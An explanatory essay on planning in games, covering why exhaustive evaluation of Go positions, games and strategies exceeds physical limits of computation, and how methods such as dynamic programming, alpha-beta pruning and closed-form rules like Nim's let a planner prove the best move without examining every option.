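# Why exhaustive planning fails in large problems such as Go, and when deliberate planning is tractable

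## What it means to plan by evaluating options

Deliberate planning means choosing an action by working out, at the time of choice, what different options would lead to. A chess player who thinks "if I take the pawn, I lose the bishop" is planning in this sense, and so is a traveller who compares three train connections before buying a ticket. The most extreme form is exhaustive evaluation, in which the planner works out the outcome of every option separately and then takes the best. A planner that could do this, and that knew what each option leads to, would always choose perfectly. In large problems such as the board game Go, however, the number of options grows so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all. Planning can still work in such problems, because a planner can sometimes find the best option without examining all the others.

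Much behaviour involves no deliberation. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with latched doors and left food in view outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recounts that the first cat to escape the simplest box spent 160 seconds in random activity before it pressed the latch by accident. By its 24th trial, the same cat pressed the latch within 6 seconds. The improvement was gradual, with no sudden insight, and Thorndike concluded that satisfaction "stamps in" whatever response came before it. On that account, the practised cat presses the latch because doing so in that box has led to satisfaction before, not because it reasons that the latch opens the door.

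Computer scientists make a similar distinction between programs. A model-based program has a representation of how actions change the situation, such as the rules of a game, and uses it to plan what to do. A model-free program learns from experience which actions tend to lead to good results, without using such a representation.

A fixed rule is another way to act without planning. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave a deliberately silly example for chess, which is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, also tried a rule that picks legal moves at random, and could generally checkmate it in four or five moves. Some fixed rules work well, such as the one for Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing matches from piles and whoever takes the last match wins. The rule is to write the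 pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11 in binary) have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Anyone who knows the rule can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon doubted that anybody would, because the rules of chess are too arbitrary and complicated. Without such a shortcut, a player who wants to choose well has to work out the consequences of possible moves.

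### The rules of Go

John Tromp and Bill Taylor reduced the rules of Go to ten short sentences in the 1990s. Their version, printed in *The game of Go*, is close to the Chinese rules.

In Go, two players, Black and White, start with an empty grid of 19 by 19 lines, which cross at 361 points. Black goes first, and the players take turns either placing one stone on an empty point or passing. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain is removed from the board. A single stone away from the edge has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

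The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point that only their stones enclose. The higher score wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White usually receives a bonus called komi, often 7.5 points. The half point rules out a tie.

One more rule, superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching note, shows why this matters on a board of four points, a1, a2, b1 and b2, where a1 touches a2 and b1 but not b2. Black plays a2, White plays b2, Black plays a1, and White plays b1, capturing both black stones. Black plays a2 again, and White captures that stone by playing a1. White now holds three of the four points. Black could capture all three stones by playing a2, but this would leave a lone black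 stone there, as after the first move. Without superko, the players could repeat this sequence forever. Superko forbids the capture, so Black must pass, White passes too, and White wins by four points. The same rule makes every game of Go finite, because the board has a finite number of arrangements and none may recur.

### Positions, lines of play and strategies

A position, or state, is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Go, the stones on the board and whose turn it is are enough for most purposes, but under a superko rule, earlier arrangements of the stones also help decide which moves are legal. Similarly, Shannon's definition of a chess position also includes whether the king and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long ago someone last captured a piece or moved a pawn, because all of these affect what the rules allow next.

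A move is one player's action on one turn. The branching factor is the average number of moves available at a position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives typical values of about 3 for checkers, 10 for Othello, 35 for chess and 250 for Go. The horizon is the number of moves ahead that a plan or search covers, so a player who considers a move and the opponent's reply has a horizon of two.

A line of play is one sequence of moves from the start of the game to its end. A game can have far more lines than positions, because many lines pass through the same position. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 lines of play but only 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as one.

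In the strict sense, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation its owner might face. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of a stylised Cold War crisis. The USSR first either issues a threat or keeps quiet. If it threatens, the US escalates or backs down, and the USSR then chooses between the same two options. The USSR's strategy must therefore specify three decisions: its opening move, its response if the US escalates, and its response if the US backs down. With two choices at each, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. One is "keep quiet; back down if the US escalates; escalate if the US backs down", although neither of the later situations can arise after the USSR keeps quiet. Slantchev insists on including those moves because whether keeping quiet is wise depends on what would have happened after a threat, which depends partly on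 what the USSR itself would have done next.

### Working backward from the end

Players can find good strategies by backward induction, which starts from the last move. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines it as first determining the best choice at each final move, then taking those choices as given and working back towards the beginning. When two players have exactly opposed interests, the procedure is also called minimax, because one player maximizes a payoff that the other minimizes.

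Plaat works through a tree small enough to check by eye. The first player has three moves, here labelled A, B and C. The opponent has three replies to each, and the game then ends with a score that the first player wants to be high and the opponent wants to be low.

| First player's move | Scores after the three replies | Score the opponent will choose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
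| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The first player should choose B, which guarantees at least 2, so the game is worth 2. A careless reply to B would give the first player 3 or 4. A and C could each lead to a 6, but an opponent who plays well never allows it. C has the highest average outcome, 4 against 3 for A and B, so it would be the better choice on average against an opponent who replied at random, but minimax would still choose B.

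The same reasoning, applied to a whole game, gives every position a definite value. Shannon took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games the result that any chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. He wrote that if two players had unlimited intellect, one would resign or offer a draw before either made a move. Go meets the same conditions because it involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the superko rule ensures that every game ends. A half point in the komi rules out draws, so one of the players can force a win from the empty board, but the theorem gives no practical way of telling which.

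### Six moves with two choices each

If two players alternate for six moves in all, with two choices at each move, there are 2^6 = 64 possible lines of play, each ending in a score.

The game has 64 endings but far more strategies, because a strategy must name a choice at every point where the player might have to move. The first player moves on turns 1, 3 and 5, when the game could be at any of 1, 4 and 16 points respectively. That makes 21 points with two choices at each, so the first player has 2^21 = 2,097,152 strategies. The second player decides at 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 points and has 2^42 strategies, about 4.4 trillion. A table pairing every strategy of one player with every strategy of the other would have 2^63 entries, roughly 9 × 10^18.

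Backward induction works back from the last turn, without such a table. On turn 6 the second player could be at any of 32 points, each with two possible scores, and keeps the lower score at each, which leaves 32 scores. On turn 5 the first player keeps the higher of each pair, which leaves 16. Turn 4 leaves 8, turn 3 leaves 4, turn 2 leaves 2, and comparing those two on turn 1 gives the value of the game. The calculation looks at 64 outcomes and makes 63 comparisons. It also marks a best choice at each of the first player's 21 points, which together form a complete strategy, and none of the other 2,097,151 strategies can guarantee a better result.

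Working through this tree takes less work than listing strategies because the best choice at any point depends only on what can follow from there. A planner can therefore work out that choice once and reuse the answer. Someone who lists strategies has to evaluate each one from scratch, even when two differ at only a single point.

Many of the two million strategies are effectively duplicates. A strategy that opens with the left-hand move also includes choices for all the situations that follow the right-hand one, even though those situations can't arise. Under any one strategy, only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of the 21 points can come up, so only 2^7 = 128 strategies differ in anything that could happen. That is still twice the number of lines of play, and the gap widens quickly as games get longer. At ten moves, there are 1,024 lines of play and about 2.1 billion strategies that differ in what could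 happen.

### Exponential growth and Shannon's count

Plain backward induction still has to visit every line of play, and the number of lines also multiplies with each move. If every position offers b choices, there are b lines after one move, b × b after two, and b^d after d. Plaat's tree, with three choices at each of two moves, has 3^2 = 9 lines. In real games, the number of choices varies by position and play ends after different numbers of moves, so b^d is an estimate, where b is the branching factor and d is a typical game length.

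| Choices per move | 6 moves | 10 moves | 20 moves | 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10^12 |
| 10 | 1 million | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^40 |
| 30 | 729 million | about 6 × 10^14 | about 3 × 10^29 | about 10^59 |

Mathematicians call this exponential growth because the number of moves is in the exponent. Faster hardware helps little. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can check every line about ten moves further ahead if there are two choices per move, but only two moves further if there are thirty.

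Shannon used a count of this kind to rule out playing chess by complete calculation. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs before a player resigns, which gives 10^120 possible lines of play. Shannon considered this conservative, since a machine would have to calculate past the resignation to checkmate. He wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move alone would take "over 10^90 years". The arithmetic gives about 3 × 10^106 years, so his figure is a correct lower bound but far too low. The lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) put present-day machines at about 10^8 times the speed Shannon assumed, which reduces the time to about 3 × 10^98 years.

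Shannon also considered a machine that would calculate nothing during play and would instead look up the right move in a dictionary of all positions. He estimated that the dictionary would need about 10^43 entries, which is far too many to store. That number is still smaller than the 10^120 lines of play by a factor of 10^77, because the same positions recur in many lines. He rejected both designs, and with them the aim of perfect chess, and sketched two types of program that stop calculating well before the end of the game and estimate who stands better.

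## The argument that no physical computer could evaluate every option in Go

Shannon's time estimate for chess assumed a machine of a particular speed, so it leaves open whether some future computer could do the job. Closing that question takes a limit that applies to every computer, whatever its design. For Go, the argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluating options one by one takes at least one physical operation per option.
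2. The laws of physics cap the number of operations that any computer can perform.
3. Go has more options than that cap.
4. So no physical computer can evaluate every option in Go one by one.
5. So any computer that plans in Go must plan selectively, leaving some options unexamined without proof that they are worse.

Step 1 follows almost directly from the meaning of exhaustive evaluation. A computer that works out each option separately must hold the result for one option and later the result for the next, so something in the machine has to change at least once per option. One operation per option is a very low estimate, because playing a game to the end takes at least one board update per move, and scoring the final position takes hundreds more operations. A program can avoid most of these updates by ordering the games so that each shares all but its last few moves with the one before,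 but it still has to make at least one change per game.

A computer can use fewer than one operation per option only if a single operation settles many options. Alpha-beta pruning does this on ordinary computers by skipping moves it can prove irrelevant, but a program that prunes no longer evaluates every option separately, so it is not an exception to step 1. Quantum search is a more serious challenge because, in a sense, it does act on every option at once.

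Step 3 depends on what counts as an option. In the everyday sense, a player facing an empty board has only 362 options, since they can play on any of 361 points or pass. The hard part is working out what each option leads to, and the amount of computation this takes differs enormously depending on whether the planner goes through positions, lines of play or strategies.

### How many positions

Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 ways to fill the board, or about 1.7 × 10^172. Most of these arrangements are illegal because they contain a chain with no liberties. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of legal arrangements without listing them. It is about 2.08 × 10^170, so roughly one arrangement in 84 is legal. The computation took more than 250,000 hours of processor time.

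This number counts only the arrangements of stones. Including whose turn it is doubles it. A program can treat up to eight arrangements as one if they are rotations or reflections of each other, but this lowers the exponent of 170 by less than 1.

### How many games

Expert Go games last about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360, lines of play. Shannon's count for chess is the same kind of estimate, and both depend heavily on assumptions about a typical game. For example, Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, mentions a common figure of 10^800, which comes from assuming 400 moves with 100 choices at each.

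The rules allow far more games than this, as the 2 by 2 board shows. It has 3^4 = 81 arrangements. The 16 with four stones are illegal because they leave no liberties, and so are the 8 in which a lone stone sits between two enemy stones, which leaves 57 legal positions. Yet Tromp and Farnebäck give the number of possible games as 386,356,909,593. A program that checked a million games a second would need about four and a half days to check them all.

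The games outrun the positions because a game is a path. It leads from the empty board through a series of positions, none of which may recur under superko, and passes let the same side place several stones in a row. On the 2 by 2 board an average position leads directly to more than three others. Each choice of where to go next multiplies the number of possible paths, and two games that visit the same positions in a different order count as different games. The gap widens quickly on slightly larger boards:

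| Board | Legal positions | Legal games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by 3 | 15 | 907 |
| 2 by 2 | 57 | 386,356,909,593 |
| 2 by 3 | 489 | about 10^86 |
| 3 by 3 | 12,675 | about 10^1,100 |
| 19 by 19 | about 2.08 × 10^170 | between 10^(10^104) and 10^(10^171) |

Tromp and Farnebäck used the same description of a game as a path to find an upper limit on the number of games on the full board. A path without repetition can visit each position only once, and they proved that the number of games cannot exceed 361 raised to the power of the number of legal positions. This limit is less than 10^(10^171), which is a 1 followed by 10^171 zeros.

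Proving that there are very many games is harder, because it requires describing a huge family of games and showing that none of them breaks superko. Walraet and Tromp (2016), in the published version of *A Googolplex of Go Games*, proved that there are at least a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). Walraet's draft explains the idea of turning the board into a counter.

Suppose black stones in the upper half of the board represent a binary number, with a stone for 1 and an empty point for 0. A marker on three points at the centre shows which half is fixed. While the marker and the black pattern stay in place, the players can do almost anything in the lower half. They only have to avoid repeating a board position within this phase, because the same marker and pattern will never occur together again. White writes a number in the lower half with white stones. Then the marker changes and the lower half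 stays fixed while Black fills the upper half with stones, White captures them all, and Black writes the next number. White's half then goes through the same cycle.

Each half has 160 points for digits, so it can go through 2^160 numbers, about 1.5 × 10^48, before it runs out. A game of this kind lasts about 10^51 moves. It has more than 10^48 phases, and in most of them the players can place their stones in any order, which multiplies the number of possible games by an enormous factor each time. This gives about 10^(10^50.97) games. Walraet then improved the scheme by using white stones as well as black ones for the digits, and by running a smaller copy of the scheme inside whichever half is free, with a still smaller copy inside that one. These changes raise the bound to 10^(10^104.77).

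A planner that evaluates every option has to include games nobody would play, such as one in which Black fills half the board while White passes, and Black then loses every stone. If the planner leaves these games out because they contain foolish moves, it is relying on some way of recognising a foolish move without working out where it leads.

### How many strategies

Tromp and Farnebäck note that, on average, about a third of the points in a legal position are empty, which leaves roughly 120 possible moves. If a strategy assigns one move to each of the 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions, there are about 120^(2.08 × 10^170) strategies. Since 120 is about 10^2.08, this is about 10^(4 × 10^170).

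Even that is too low. Under superko, a strategy in the strict sense has to name a move for every possible history of the game, not just for every arrangement of the stones, and there are at least as many histories as games. Most histories leave at least two choices, so the number of strategies exceeds 10^(10^(10^104)).

### What physics allows

A computer performs an operation by changing its physical state. When a memory cell goes from 0 to 1, it ends up in a state that a measurement can tell apart from the earlier one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that reaching an orthogonal state takes a minimum time, which depends on energy:

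t ≥ h / 4E

If every operation takes a machine to an orthogonal state, the machine can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. E is the machine's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

*Spacetime foam* (Ng, 2008) gives a short version of the proof. Quantum mechanics describes any state as a sum of parts with definite energies. Each part has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, faster for higher energies. The hands start out pointing the same way, and the system reaches an orthogonal state when the hands, weighted by the share of each part, add up to zero. Let R and I be the real and imaginary parts of this weighted sum. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to each hand and taking the weighted sum gives R ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + 2I/π. When the hands cancel, R and I are both zero, so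 4Et/h must be at least 1. The hands turn more slowly in a system with little energy, so they take longer to cancel.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used this bound to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. He counted all of the machine's mass as available energy, according to E = mc^2. That is about 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because they also share the energy, so each one runs proportionally slower.

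A normal machine could not come near this figure, because nearly all of its energy is in the mass of its atoms. Lloyd's computer would have to convert its matter into radiation, and its memory would resemble a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in 10^10 went wrong, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with its atoms intact, Lloyd estimates a limit nearer 10^40 operations per second.

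An older figure, Bremermann's limit, is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived it in 1962 from E = mc^2 and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls the validity of his treatment largely disputed. Lloyd's own figure is exactly four times as large, so Bremermann's number has held up better than his derivation. Bremermann also calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10^93 bits.

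Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) extends the calculation to the region of space from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Multiplying the region's volume by the density of matter, about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, gives the amount of matter it contains. Converting that matter to energy gives a maximum rate of operations, and multiplying this rate by the universe's age of about 10^10 years gives about 10^120 operations. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the storage limit rises to about 10^120 bits, although Lloyd warns that a firm answer would need a quantum theory of gravity, which does not yet exist.

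By coincidence, 10^120 is also Shannon's estimate of the number of lines of play in chess, so a computer made of the whole visible universe could have checked each line about once. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10^21 operations per second. At that speed, they would have performed only about 4 × 10^38 operations since the Big Bang.

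### The size of the shortfall

Taking 10^120 operations as the cap, and allowing one operation per option, the shortfall in Go is as follows:

| What the computer goes through | Number | Number divided by 10^120 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 2.08 × 10^170 | 2 × 10^50 |
| Lines of play of normal length | about 10^360 | 10^240 |
| All legal games | more than 10^(10^104) | more than 10^(10^104) |
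| Strategies, one move per position | about 10^(4 × 10^170) | about 10^(4 × 10^170) |

In the last two rows, dividing by 10^120 makes no visible difference. It subtracts 120 from an exponent that is itself more than 10^104.

Another measure of the shortfall is how far ahead a computer could check every line of play, with 250 choices at each move and one operation per line.

| Computer | Operations | Moves ahead |
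|---|---|---|
| All the world's computers, for one year | 3 × 10^28 | 11 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for one year | 2 × 10^58 | 24 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer, for the age of the Earth | 10^93 | 38 |
| The visible universe, since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 50 |

An expert game lasts about 150 moves, so the universe would get a third of the way.

No physical computer could store even one Go strategy written out as a table, let alone evaluate it. The table would have an entry for each of 2.08 × 10^170 positions, and each entry would take about 7 bits to distinguish among 120 moves. It would therefore need about 1.5 × 10^171 bits, which is 10^81 times what the universe can hold, or 10^51 times if gravitational degrees of freedom can also store information.

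Some strategies have much shorter descriptions, such as "play on the first legal point, counting from the top left". But 10^120 bits can hold only about 2^(10^120) different descriptions, far fewer than the 10^(4 × 10^170) strategies. Almost every Go strategy is therefore impossible to write down in the visible universe, in any notation.

A similar problem affects the number of games. Replying on a mailing list to Jasiek's *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), Tromp wrote that nobody will ever know the exact figure, because it has more than 10^100 digits and the known universe has no room for them. That is right if only matter can store the digits. With Lloyd's larger figure of 10^120 bits, a number near the lower bound would just fit, but one near the upper bound would not.

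### Is energy really what limits speed?

The most direct challenge to step 2 is Jordan (2017), *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, which showed that an assumption behind Lloyd's figures can fail. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how often a system can change to an orthogonal state, and Lloyd's figures assume that each operation needs such a change.

Jordan's machine contains a quantum clock that records which step the computation has reached. The clock is in a combination of very many neighbouring steps at once, which forms a broad wave. As the wave moves forward, each state of the machine overlaps heavily with the one just before it, so the whole computation passes through only a handful of orthogonal states, however many steps it contains. The number of operations per unit of energy can therefore grow without limit. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the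 uncertainties are linked, so the steps still take effect in the right order.

In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) argues that a single-qubit computer that stores information in non-orthogonal states can solve a certain problem faster than the bound would allow a classical machine to.

Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of computation, but thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited speed. If there are limits on how densely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals can travel, then two neighbouring bits need a minimum time to interact, which would cap the speed of computation. Jordan also leaves open whether his machine could work with noise, and whether its speed could grow without limit while the forces between its parts stay bounded. Step 2 is therefore plausible, but it depends on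 more than the Margolus-Levitin theorem, and the figure of 10^120 is less certain than the theorem.

The claim that no computer could go through every legal position depends on the energy limit. A very crude cap without that limit uses the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which is the scale at which quantum effects and gravity become equally important. About 10^61 Planck times have passed since the Big Bang, so if each of Lloyd's 10^120 bits could flip once in every Planck time, the total so far would be 10^181 flips, more than the number of legal positions. No known machine could work this way, and Jordan cautions that simple reasoning about space may break down at such scales. Even with 10^181 flips, the 10^360 lines of play would remain out of reach by a factor of 10^179.

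### Reversible computing

An argument that exhaustive evaluation is impossible cannot rest on the heat released by erasing bits. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. But in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any computation in steps that lose no information and could run backwards, so in principle it need not release this heat.

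The cap in step 2 depends on how much energy the machine contains while it operates, not on how much it uses up, so it applies even to a reversible machine that recovers all of its energy afterwards.

Reversible machines also have trouble with errors. Reilly and Lloyd point out that correcting errors uses up blank bits in proportion to the length of the computation. An ordinary computer can release the resulting disorder into its surroundings, but a computer made of the entire visible universe has no surroundings. By their formula, 10^120 operations would fill all 10^90 bits with records of past errors unless fewer than about one operation in 10^32 went wrong.

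### Quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find a marked item in an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs about N. The quantum computer starts in a combined state that includes every item with equal weight. Each step shifts a little weight towards the marked item, until a measurement will very probably find it. Other researchers proved that no quantum method can do better when the list has no structure to exploit. Later work found quantum methods that give a nearly square-root speedup on game trees, in which the two players' aims alternate.

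This defeats step 1 as it stands, since the computer takes far fewer steps than there are options. But exhaustive planning in Go is still impossible. A square root halves the exponent, so 10^360 lines of play become 10^180 steps, which is still 10^60 times the cap. The cap would allow a search 100 moves ahead instead of 50. The number of all legal games has an exponent larger than 10^104, so halving that exponent still leaves the total far above the cap, and the same is true for strategies.

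To search all 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions in Go, a quantum computer would need roughly the square root of that number of operations, or about 1.4 × 10^85. This is well under the limit of 10^120 total operations, so that limit alone does not rule out the search.

Grover's search would not produce a perfect player, for two reasons. First, it would take too long. Its steps have to run one after another, and fitting 10^85 of them into the age of the universe would leave about 3 × 10^-68 seconds for each, far less than the Planck time. Splitting the list among many machines would shorten the search but lose part of the quantum speedup. Second, the search can only look for something the computer can recognise, such as a legal position with an unusually large number of chains. A computer cannot tell from the stones alone whether a position is a win for Black, because that depends on the positions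 that could follow and, under superko, on the ones that came before.

### A longer future and unknown physics

Lloyd's total covers only the time since the Big Bang, and it will rise. In the long run it will probably grow only in proportion to time, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant matter permanently out of reach and leaves a fixed stock to compute with. At that rate, the total would match the number of legal positions when the universe is about 10^60 years old, and the number of normal-length lines of play at about 10^250 years. In Lloyd's formula, the total grows with the square of the universe's age, because light from more matter has time to arrive. That gives dates of about 10^35 and 10^130 years, which are probably far too early. In either case, the computer would have to keep working, with a supply of usable energy, for far longer than any player could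 wait to make a move.

Future discoveries in physics might raise the cap, so step 2 can never be as certain as the counts in step 3, which are pure mathematics. For the legal positions, new physics would have to improve on Lloyd's limit by a factor of 10^50. That would be an extraordinary discovery, but Jordan's result shows that a limit can depend on assumptions nobody had noticed. For all legal games, even an improvement by a factor of 10^1,000 would make no practical difference. Evaluating them all would require a machine that could perform infinitely many operations, or close to it.

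### Why step 5 does not follow

Steps 1 to 4, with step 1 adjusted for the quantum gain, make a strong case against listing lines of play, games or strategies. They do not show that a computer has to choose its moves without proof. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that no computer can sort 100 names alphabetically, because the names have about 9 × 10^157 possible orders, far more than 10^120, and no computer could examine them one by one. Any phone can sort the list in a fraction of a second, with fewer than 600 comparisons between pairs of names, and the result is certain to be correct. This is possible because each comparison rules out a huge number of orders that the program never looks at.

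The same warning applies to Go on a 3 by 3 board. It has about 10^1,100 possible games, so steps 1 to 4 apply in full, even though the board has only nine points and its 12,675 positions would fit in a small file.

Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires a further premise that only evaluating every option in Go could prove which one is best. Bremermann did not assume this about large problems in general. He thought that sheer quantity of processing would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, and concluded that people would have to look for refinements and tricks. Such tricks can leave options out, with or without proof that those options are worse.

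## Finding the best strategy without examining every option

In many games, a planner can prove which option is best without evaluating every one. It can leave almost all of them unexamined when options share parts or when a single fact is enough to judge a whole group.

### Merging repeated positions

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last match wins. This game has 10,946 lines of play. But what can happen next depends only on how many matches remain, so a planner needs to evaluate only 21 positions, from 0 to 20 matches. A player who faces an empty pile has lost. A player who faces one or two matches takes them and wins. With three matches left, either move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. Repeating this reasoning for larger piles shows that the player to move loses at every multiple of three and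 wins everywhere else. From 20, the winning move is to take two and leave 18. With 100 matches there are about 5.7 × 10^20 lines of play, but only 101 positions.

Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming. A program solves each smaller problem once, stores the answer, and looks it up whenever the same problem comes up again. Game programs keep these answers in a transposition table. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) calculated in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* that such a table cut the smallest possible search by a factor of 4 in chess when looking nine moves ahead, and by a factor of 9 in checkers when looking 15 moves ahead. The saving was smaller in Othello because one move can flip pieces across the board, so the same moves in a different order often lead to a different position.

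Tromp and Farnebäck counted the legal Go positions in a similar way. Their method is easiest to follow on a single-row board. The program works from left to right and only needs to store whether the row so far ends in an empty point, a stone whose chain has a liberty, or a stone whose chain still needs one.

| Points so far | Ends in an empty point | Ends in a stone with a liberty | Ends in a stone that still needs one | Legal rows |
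|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |
| 5 | 53 | 60 | 34 | 113 |

Each line of the table follows from the one above. An empty point can come after anything, so its count is the sum of the three previous counts. A stone has a liberty if it follows an empty point, whatever the stone's colour, or joins a chain that already has one. A stone still needs a liberty if it sits next to an enemy chain that has one, or joins a chain that still needs one. A finished row is legal if it does not end in a stone that still needs a liberty.

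To count the legal positions on the full board, the program adds one point at a time and tracks a border 19 points long. The border can take at most about 3.6 × 10^11 forms, if forms that differ only by swapping the colours count as one. The program takes 361 steps, and Tromp and Farnebäck ran it nine times because they stored only remainders of the counts. In total, it needed roughly 10^15 updates to count 10^170 positions. But counting legal positions is much easier than finding the best move, because a position's legality depends only on the stones in it.

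In Connect Four, a program can also work out the values of whole groups of positions together. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) represents sets of positions as decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about the cells. Positions share every part of the network where the remaining questions and answers are the same. A diagram with about 60 million nodes could hold all 4.5 × 10^12 positions.

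Böck's program first built the set of positions that can arise after each move, then worked backward from the full boards, sorting each set into wins, draws and losses. This took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table, about one byte for every 50 positions. Earlier researchers had estimated that a related method would take 93 days. The savings depend heavily on how the diagram describes the board. Solving the game with the standard description required more memory than Böck had available, so the program used a more compact one.

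### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result. In Plaat's small tree, the first player chooses between A, B and C. If a program searches B first, it finds replies that give 3, 4 and 2, so B guarantees a score of 2. At A, the first reply gives 6 and the second gives 1. The opponent can therefore hold A to 1 or less, which is worse than B whatever the third reply gives, so the program skips it. At C, the first reply already gives 1, so the program skips the other two. This proves that B is best after the program has examined six of the nine scores.

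In larger trees, the program tracks two bounds. Alpha is the score the first player can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already limit the first player to. The program stops examining a position as soon as its value is certain to fall outside these bounds.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had tried the reply worth 1 first at A, it would have needed only five scores. If it had started with the worst moves for each side, it would have needed all nine. With b choices at each of d moves, the best possible order leaves

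b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

endings to examine, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the formula to Michael Levin in 1961.

The formula counts the endings that a proof must cover. To prove that the small game is worth exactly 2, the program needs one strategy that guarantees the first player at least 2 and another that lets the opponent hold the first player to at most 2. Each strategy needs only one move at each position where its own side plays, but it must cover every move by the other side. If d is even, each strategy therefore covers b^(d/2) endings. The two strategies share one ending, reached when both sides follow them, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1. For six moves with two choices each, that is 15 of the 64 endings.

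For long games, this roughly halves the exponent, so a program can look twice as far ahead with the same effort. With an average order, the number of endings is closer to b^(3d/4), according to lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013). In Go, even the best order would leave about 10^180 endings to examine, far above the cap of 10^120 operations. No order can do better, because any proof must include both strategies. A proof can be smaller only if it merges repeated positions or establishes the result before the game ends.

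In practice, programs order moves well. Plaat and colleagues tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At deeply searched positions where one good move was enough for a cutoff, the first move the programs tried worked more than 90% of the time. They also found that the usual measure of a perfect search overstates how much searching is necessary. When several moves would each produce a cutoff, some need a much smaller proof than others, but programs normally stop at the first one that works. Finding the smallest proof is feasible only for very shallow searches, because the savings from merged positions depend on which other moves the proof includes.

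### Proofs without search

The binary rule for Nim settles every position without any search. If every column of binary digits contains an even number of ones, any move leaves some column odd, because it changes at least one digit in exactly one pile. If some column is odd, the player to move can make every column even by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a pile with a one in it, and flipping that pile's digits in all the odd columns. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal.

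With piles of 1, 2 and 4 matches (001, 010 and 100 in binary), every column has an odd number of 1s. Flipping all three digits of the last pile turns it into 011, or 3, so the winning move is to take one match from it. When no matches remain, every column is even and the player to move has just lost. A player who always leaves every column even therefore wins. Three piles of a million matches have about 10^18 positions, but a person can find the right move with pencil and paper.

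In Hex, we can prove which player has a winning strategy without finding the strategy. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw, because exactly one player must succeed. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy called for a cell the first player already held, they could place a stone anywhere else, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size.

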